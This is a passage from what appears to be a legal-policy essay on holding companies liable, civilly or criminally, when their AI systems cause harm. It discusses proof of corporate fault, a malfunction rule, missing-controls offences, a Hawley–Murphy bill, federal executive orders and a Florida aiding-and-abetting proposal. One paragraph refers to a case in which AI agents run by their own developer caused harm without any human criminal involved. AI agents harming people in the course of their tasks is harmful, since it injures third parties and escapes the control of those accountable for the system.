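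It can also be difficult to prove that a company's carelessness caused a particular harm. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, notes that AI systems are opaque and that several companies may have contributed to the system that caused it. He doubts that strict liability suits AI in general, because its risks vary so much between uses, and he expects managers' personal fault to matter less over time as the law focuses on the company as a whole. He thinks most harms can be traced to a corporate failure, for example in testing or supervision.

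One response comes from product liability law, where a court can sometimes infer a defect from the way a product failed. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar malfunction rule for negligence claims over AI models. Such an inference may be fair for deciding who pays damages, but it is a weak basis for sending someone to prison. An offence based on missing controls avoids much of the difficulty, because prosecutors need to prove only that the controls were missing.

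RedState compares the Hawley and Murphy bill to making car manufacturers liable when a robber uses one of their cars to get away. The comparison works when a criminal misuses a model that its developer made with reasonable care, but not for the Hugging Face case, where no human criminal was involved and the developer was running the agents itself. RedState also argues that heavy liability would slow American companies in their race with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson made much the same point about regulation when he rejected calls for an emergency session. A rule that convicts only careless companies would slow careful ones less than strict criminal liability would, which is one of Slabe's reasons for opposing strict liability.

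Federal policy is a further obstacle, because Executive Order 14294 discourages prosecution of strict-liability regulatory offences. Congress could still create a new crime, but the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute it. According to Baker McKenzie, a June 2026 order tells the department to give priority to people who use AI agents for harmful purposes, which directs prosecutors toward misuse rather than careless developers. The Hawley and Murphy bill fits federal policy better than a copy of *Park* would, because it requires at least a reason to know.

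State prosecutors do not have to follow either order. Forkast describes a proposal in Florida to use the state's existing aiding and abetting law against people who own, control or profit from an AI system that helps someone commit a crime. But aiding a crime normally requires intending to help it, so a state that wanted to charge an executive who was only careless would probably need a new offence too.
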